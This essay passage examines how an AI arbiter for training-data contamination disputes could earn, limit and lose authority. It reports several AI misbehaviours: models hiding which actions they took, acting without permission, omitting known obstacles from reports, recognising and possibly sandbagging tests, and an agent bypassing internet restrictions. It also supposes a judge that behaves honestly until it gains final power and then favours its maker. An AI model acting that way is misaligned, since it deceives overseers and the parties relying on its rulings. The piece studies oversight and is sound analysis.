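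The appeal panel could avoid most of this damage by not ruling on the facts. It could instead ask whether the judge had read all the evidence, had a conflict of interest, and had answered the question the parties asked, and whether anyone had withheld records. These questions resemble the grounds in the Federal Arbitration Act, and people can assess them without being as intelligent as the judge. If the panel found a fault, it could send the case back for a new hearing, before a different judge if there was one. A correct verdict would then usually survive an unnecessary appeal.

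This would leave a losing party with no human remedy when the judge had all the evidence and still got the answer wrong. Some parties would want more protection, but in 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled that parties can't add to the Act's grounds by contract. They can still agree to have a second arbitrator hear appeals on the facts. A second AI would be useful in that role only if it didn't tend to make the same mistakes as the first.

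Under the Act, a losing party has three months to challenge an award. LaPaglia's lawyers received the award in his case on January 8, 2025, and he filed his petition on April 8. Three months is enough to notice an odd sentence about Roblox, but a deleted training file might turn up in a backup three years later. The parties could agree that a verdict becomes final after a fixed time unless one side hid evidence, in which case it stays open to challenge indefinitely. A company that had disclosed everything could then eventually stop defending itself.

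### Would accuracy be enough?

People might stop asking about consent and appeals once an AI judge had been right for long enough. Volokh expects early hostility to fade, as it did with in vitro fertilisation. In a 1969 poll, 26% of Americans approved of the procedure and 62% disapproved. In a different pollster's 1978 survey, 60% were in favour and 28% against. The fairness experiments also offer some support for his view. In an exploratory analysis, doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness explained more of the gap than doubts that it could understand John or give him a voice. The researchers suggest that superior accuracy might eventually close the gap.

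Yet the participants in those experiments had read that both the human and the algorithm were highly accurate. Many evidently didn't believe this about the algorithm, so a company probably wouldn't win Thom over by announcing its judge's error rate. People could see that in vitro fertilisation produced healthy babies, but a wrong verdict on contamination looks just like a right one, so the loser may never learn which it was.

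When people can check an answer themselves, they care much less about who had the right to give it. Nobody asked mathematicians to consent to Lean's verdict on the Navier–Stokes proof, and hardly any of them have objected. Consent, independence and appeal matter most for findings about influence and decisions about credit, which the parties can't check themselves.

Even when a judge's accuracy rate is known, the chance that a verdict is wrong depends on which side lost. Suppose researchers bring 1,000 complaints, of which 100 are justified, and a judge is right 99% of the time about both kinds. It will uphold 99 justified complaints and 9 unjustified ones. It will reject 891 unjustified complaints and 1 justified one. If a researcher loses, the chance that the verdict is wrong is 1 in 892, or about 0.1%, and the researcher should probably accept it. If a company loses, the chance is 9 in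 108, or about 8%, and the company would have good reason to want an appeal.

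## How could trust in such a judge be earned, limited and withdrawn?

The 99% in that example would have to be based on a track record, which no judge would have on its first day. People could give it little power at first and more as the evidence built up. They would also need a way to take the power back.

### A ladder of authority

The judge would have the least power as an adviser. A randomised trial showing that people decide better with its advice than without it would be enough to justify using it in this role. A wrong opinion would do limited harm as long as readers sometimes rejected the judge's advice. If they never did, the judge would in effect be deciding the cases, though nobody had agreed to that. It would therefore be worth recording how often people overrule it and how often they are right to.

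A default decision-maker's verdict would take effect unless a party objected within, say, 60 days. If someone objected, people would decide the case afresh. Examiners would need to know the judge's error rate on similar cases and whether losers object when a verdict is wrong. Suppose the judge wrongly rules against 20 doctoral students and 20 companies. If 5 of the students and 18 of the companies object, and every objection succeeds, 15 wrong verdicts against students will stand, but only 2 against companies. Most of the uncorrected mistakes would therefore fall on students, even if the judge was equally accurate for both groups.

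If an AI arbiter's rulings were binding, its honest mistakes about the facts would usually stand, because the loser could appeal only on procedure. Before it gets this much power, people should see it rule against its own maker in planted cases, and both sides should have a chance to inspect it.

Making the judge a final authority would let its mistakes stand even after everyone knew about them. A good track record can't justify this last step, because a backup could still turn up later with evidence the judge never saw. The main benefit of ruling out appeals would be an end to the dispute, and a time limit on appeals provides most of that.

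Whether a step up is worth taking depends on the stakes as well as on the judge. Let *s* be the saving per case when people no longer have to decide it, *e* the judge's error rate, *q* the extra share of its errors that would go uncorrected, and *L* the loss from each uncorrected error. The step saves more than it costs if

e < s / (q × L).

Suppose a human decision costs $5,000. People who decide with the judge's advice correct 60% of its errors, while objections to a default verdict would correct only 20%, so *q* is 0.4. If an uncorrected error costs $200,000, the judge could become the default decision-maker with an error rate of up to 6.25%. If an error costs $10 million, the limit falls to 0.125%, and the judge would have to decide about 2,400 planted cases without a mistake to show that it met the limit. The formula leaves out correct verdicts that people would wrongly overrule, which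 is a reason to give the judge more power. It also assumes that credit for a proof has a price.

The judge could have more power over some questions than others. It might decide by default whether a training file contains a certain draft, which an engineer can check, but only advise on whether the draft influenced a proof.

AI companies already do something similar with their own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new tests of alignment (how well a model does what people intend) that can block a model from internal use. A model that passes is restricted for a period before more staff can use it as a coding agent. Monitoring software alerts people who can stop its work.

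### Advisers that earn trust

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber proposes AI advisers for a much larger problem than contamination. He hopes they could help humanity avoid an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems build ever more capable AI systems faster than people can react. He says people must trust the advisers, the advisers must deserve that trust by using reliable methods to find the truth, and they must share enough of those methods that people and other advisers can trust their reasoning. If these conditions were met and the danger were real, everyone's adviser would warn of it, and everyone would know that the others had heard the same warning.

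In a contamination dispute, this might remove the need for an arbiter. OpenAI and Buckmaster could each consult their own adviser. If both advisers put the probability of influence at 30%, and each side knew the other had received the same figure, the two sides would have only the remedy left to argue about.

Goldhaber lists several objections himself. Advisers might flatter their users, in which case OpenAI's adviser would report 5% and Buckmaster's 70%. Companies that build advisers have an incentive to make them play down the risks of AI, and would have the same incentive with contamination. Many groups would claim that their AI was truthful, and people might be unable to tell which claims to believe. He also worries that people would gradually hand over their decisions to advisers, and that trustworthy advisers might take much longer to build than merely clever ones.

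The most serious objection is that Goldhaber assumes the advisers will give good answers, when it may be too hard to confirm that they do. Shared methods don't solve this, because two advisers can agree on 30% for the same bad reason. But he is right that an adviser loses its value once its makers choose its answers. An OpenAI adviser that always gave a low figure would be no use even to OpenAI, since nobody else would believe it.

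Some advocates of "AI intellectuals", systems that would do the work of analysts and commentators, would build trust more gradually. They would start with a system about twice as good as the best human analysts, test it on forecasts and similar tasks, and use it to help decide what to build next. Sceptics reply that strategic advice is hard to test, so people may never trust it enough to act on it. The advocates answer that human experts are hardly tested either, and that most prominent ones would refuse to be tested.

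That answer is fair when people are choosing between advisers, but it is less persuasive for an arbiter, because an untested human expert seldom has power over every case. Asking the system about the next step also creates a conflict of interest when that step would give it more authority. People could hear its opinion, but somebody else would have to decide.

Forecasts, such as the probability that a backup contains a certain file, would be good evidence because a judge could make them before anyone knew the answer. But testing calibration takes many forecasts. If a well-calibrated judge makes 100 independent claims with 90% confidence, about 90 will be true, usually between 84 and 96. An overconfident judge whose claims are true only 85% of the time would also land in that range about two times in three.

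### Why a good record may not carry over

A track record belongs to a particular version of a model, and companies replace their models every few months. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reported that the model was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope. The version planned for October was worse at this. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI then planned to investigate the cause of the decline, so the company apparently did not know in advance that the update would have this effect.

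Even a small change in how a model reports its work could matter if the model is a judge. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* notes that it is more concise by default than earlier models. Shorter answers are usually welcome, but a shorter ruling might leave out a qualification. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a more worrying result from OpenAI's own tests, in which the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

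Suppose a judge with this habit searches a company's files for a draft, can't open half the folders, and reports only that it found nothing. Readers who didn't know about the unopened folders would treat the report as much stronger evidence of innocence than it was.

People could avoid such surprises by keeping the same version for years. But they would lose the benefit of better models, and a judge from 2026 might struggle to follow the work of agents from 2029. If they updated the judge, they would have to test each new version and move it down the ladder until it passed. The tests can also be wrong. OpenAI corrected some of its published health scores for GPT-6 Astra after finding that it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

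A judge's record can also mislead even if the judge hasn't changed, because hard cases differ from most of those it has decided. Suppose it errs in 0.1% of routine cases and 20% of hard ones. If 950 of its first 1,000 cases are routine, it will make about 11 mistakes, and its makers could truthfully say it was right about 99% of the time. Buckmaster, whose case is hard, would face a 20% risk of a wrong verdict. Companies and researchers would also learn to settle routine cases without a judge, so over time the judge would hear mostly hard ones.

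A dishonest judge might deliberately earn a perfect record. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the judge would rule honestly until it became a final authority and then start to protect its maker. Until then, it would give the same verdicts as an honest judge of equal skill, so even ten thousand correct rulings would leave the chance at 5%. A record from the lower rungs is the weakest evidence against this kind of dishonesty, because the judge earned it when it had least to gain from cheating.

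Nobody has shown that any current model is this patient, but testers already have trouble ruling it out. Apollo, an outside evaluator quoted in the AI publication Transformer, said GPT-6 Astra suspected it was being tested so often that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. OpenAI conceded that if the model secretly underperformed in a test, "we would likely be unable to catch it." Six days after the release, the company added a note to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

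According to OpenAI findings quoted by thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. He argues that similar alignment scores for the two models therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. That conclusion may be too strong, because a model can recognise a test and behave no differently. But the scores are weaker evidence of alignment than they would be if the model could not recognise tests.

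### The GPT-6.1 Astra decision

OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare example of a company withholding trust from its own model. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but confirmed on September 28 that it would not. According to the Wall Street Journal's report, carried by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, internal testers found that the model was not always honest about which actions it had taken. They also found that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

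Both faults would be serious in a contamination judge, which would have to report accurately what it had searched and open only the files it had permission to read. They seem to have come with an improvement in GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and having it persist when it meets resistance. People would want a judge to keep looking for a missing file, but not to break into somebody's account to find it.

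OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and alone decided not to release the model. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns* quotes Jain as saying that the company has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users, but the press accounts give no scores that outsiders could compare with that bar. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra and found it more likely than its predecessors to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. No account of the GPT-6.1 decision says that the institute or any other outside body had a vote.

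OpenAI deserves some credit for the decision, because it gave up a product on the eve of its annual developer conference. It shows that internal tests can stop a release the company wants to make. But if a company alone decides when to withhold trust, it can also restore that trust without anyone else's agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came out nearly two months later, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The new model's tendency to omit obstacles resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, though it may be much milder. OpenAI judged it acceptable, but a mathematician whose case was being decided by such a model might have disagreed.

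Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier than withdrawing a judge would be, because no customer depended on the new model yet and those who wanted an Astra model could keep using the previous one.

### How would people know that the judge had failed?

OpenAI's testers could see what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra. But if a superintelligent judge made a mistake, the judge itself might be the system best able to find it. People could ask it to review its own rulings, and they should take any admission of error seriously. They would learn little if it reported no mistakes, because a judge that was biased or had missed something would probably report the same.

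After appointing the judge, examiners could keep mixing planted cases with the real ones, but this would be a slow way to detect a rise in errors. Suppose one case in 20 is planted and an update raises the judge's error rate to 5%. On average, the judge would decide 400 cases before it got a planted one wrong, and by then it would also have got about 19 real ones wrong. If the judge could recognise the planted cases, it might never get one wrong.

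Contradictions are easier to find, because nobody needs to know the right answer to spot them. People could wipe the judge's memory and resubmit old cases with the documents in a different order. If it reverses itself in 4% of them, one of the two verdicts must be wrong each time, so its average error rate across both rounds is at least 2%. The true rate could be far higher, because a judge that always makes the same mistake never contradicts itself. Contradictions between different cases are harder to interpret. If a judge treated an unusual exponent as a sign of copying in March and as routine in June, it might have made a mistake, or somebody might have published the exponent in May, giving people a way to learn it without copying.

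Sometimes a document surfaces years after a verdict, in a lawsuit or an old backup. Such documents are rare, but they are strong evidence of whether the judge was right, partly because the judge had no way to recognise the case as a test. If documents eventually expose one wrong acquittal in 20, a single discovery suggests that there are about 19 others. They mostly reveal wrong acquittals, because a forgotten file can prove that a draft was in the training data but can hardly ever prove that it wasn't. A company that the judge wrongly condemned might therefore never be cleared.

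Whistleblowers can reveal things that no test of the model would show. An engineer might know that a manager removed a folder before the judge saw the records, or changed the judge's instructions for one case. Whistleblowers need somewhere to report outside both the company and the organisation that runs the judge, and protection from the confidentiality terms in their contracts. They can't help if a bias arose in training without anyone's knowledge.

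These signals would often conflict, and the people who received them would have reasons to act on them or ignore them. Even professional testers disagree. thezvi reports that OpenAI's tests showed little progress in GPT-6.2 Astra's biological capabilities, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. The parties would therefore need to agree in advance on who could suspend the judge and on what evidence. For example, two failures on planted cases within a year might suspend it automatically. If anyone could suspend it just by raising a doubt, companies that expected to lose would raise doubts all the time.

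Somebody also has to act on the signal, because an AI judge could issue many verdicts before it is stopped. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, Mint reports, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours.

### What to use instead, and which cases to reopen

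People can suspend a judge only if they have something to use in its place. Suppose the judge decides 1,000 disputes a year and the only human panel can decide 50. During a six-month suspension, 500 new disputes would arrive and the panel would settle 25, leaving a backlog of 475. That backlog would create strong pressure to reinstate the judge, whether or not anyone had found the fault.

It would help to keep an older version of the judge that had passed its tests, much as OpenAI's customers kept GPT-6 Astra. But the older version might have the same fault. A human panel with a weaker AI would be slower and less accurate, but more likely to make different mistakes from the judge's. The panel would need regular cases and a budget even when the judge seemed to be working perfectly. During a suspension, it could take the disputes with the most at stake, while the judge went back to advising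 on the rest.

Past verdicts are a larger problem. If examiners found a fault after five years, the judge might already have issued 5,000 verdicts. The panel could not reopen every case, and doing so would be unfair to people who had relied on correct rulings. But if it reopened none, the victims of the fault would have no remedy, like many of the Horizon subpostmasters until Parliament intervened.

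A better rule would start with the fault found in the judge. If the judge had underestimated how much a reworded draft could help a model, for example, examiners could list every case in which that estimate might have changed the result. They could rerun those cases on a corrected version of the judge and send any whose result changed to the human panel. A losing party on the list shouldn't need new evidence, because the fault is the new evidence. For the same reason, the fixed time after which verdicts become final shouldn't apply to these cases.

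The rule would also have to specify who pays for wrong rulings. If a company had paid a researcher after a wrong ruling and he had spent the money in good faith, taking it back would punish him for a mistake he didn't make. The organisation that ran the judge could instead pay into a fund for such cases from the start, which would give it a modest reason to look for faults. Although a journal can quickly correct an acknowledgement, some effects of a wrong ruling can't be reversed, such as a job going to someone else.

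### An illustration

The illustrative procedure below combines these ideas for the Navier–Stokes dispute. Nobody has agreed to it or tested it.

1. OpenAI and Buckmaster seal their records with an outside custodian, which publishes a hash of each file. His include the drafts, with dates, and his Codex sessions. OpenAI's include the training files, any exercises it derived from customers' data, the prompts and the agents' messages. An engineer from outside the company watches OpenAI compile them.
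2. Both sides agree on one fixed version of a model and on the exact questions. They ask whether the drafts, or anything derived from them, were in the training data, and by how much the drafts raised the chance of finding the proof within 88 hours.
3. The custodian runs the model on computers without internet access and then deletes its memory of the case.
4. The parties receive a finding on each question, a confidence level, and pointers to the evidence, including any files that the judge could not open.
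5. Engineers check the pointers. Three mathematicians, one chosen by each side and the third by the other two, decide on credit and remedy under a rule that both sides accepted beforehand.
6. Either side may appeal within 90 days on grounds of procedure. There is no time limit if it later turns out that someone hid records or that the model was faulty.

The judge does not give the parties a long explanation, because a superintelligence could write a persuasive one for either side, and because the explanation might reveal other customers' secrets. The judge should state its confidence under each of several starting assumptions, since OpenAI and Buckmaster would start from different ones.

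Suppose the judge reports with 97% confidence that one training file contains an exercise derived from the August 12 draft, and with 80% confidence that the drafts raised the chance of success by 5 to 25 percentage points. It cites the file, four messages between agents, and a deleted folder it could not read. An engineer can open the file and settle the question of access in an hour.

The estimate of influence is much weaker, because the four messages can't show what would have happened without the drafts. Both sides would have to take the range of 5 to 25 points largely on trust. If their rule required an acknowledgement above 10 points, the range wouldn't settle whether one was due. The mathematicians would then have to decide who should bear the uncertainty, unless the parties had agreed beforehand on who carries the burden of proof.

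Disagreement over which model to use might prevent the procedure from starting. OpenAI would hardly accept Claude, and Buckmaster would not accept a GPT model. If they settled on a weaker neutral model, they could put the same questions to Claude and a GPT model as advisers, to get some idea of what the neutral model was missing.

The sealed records are the weakest point, because neither the hashes nor the engineer can recover what OpenAI deleted before the dispute began or reconnect a de-identified draft with its author. If the judge then found nothing, it would have no evidence to point to and could give Buckmaster only a confidence level, which would depend on how complete OpenAI's records were.
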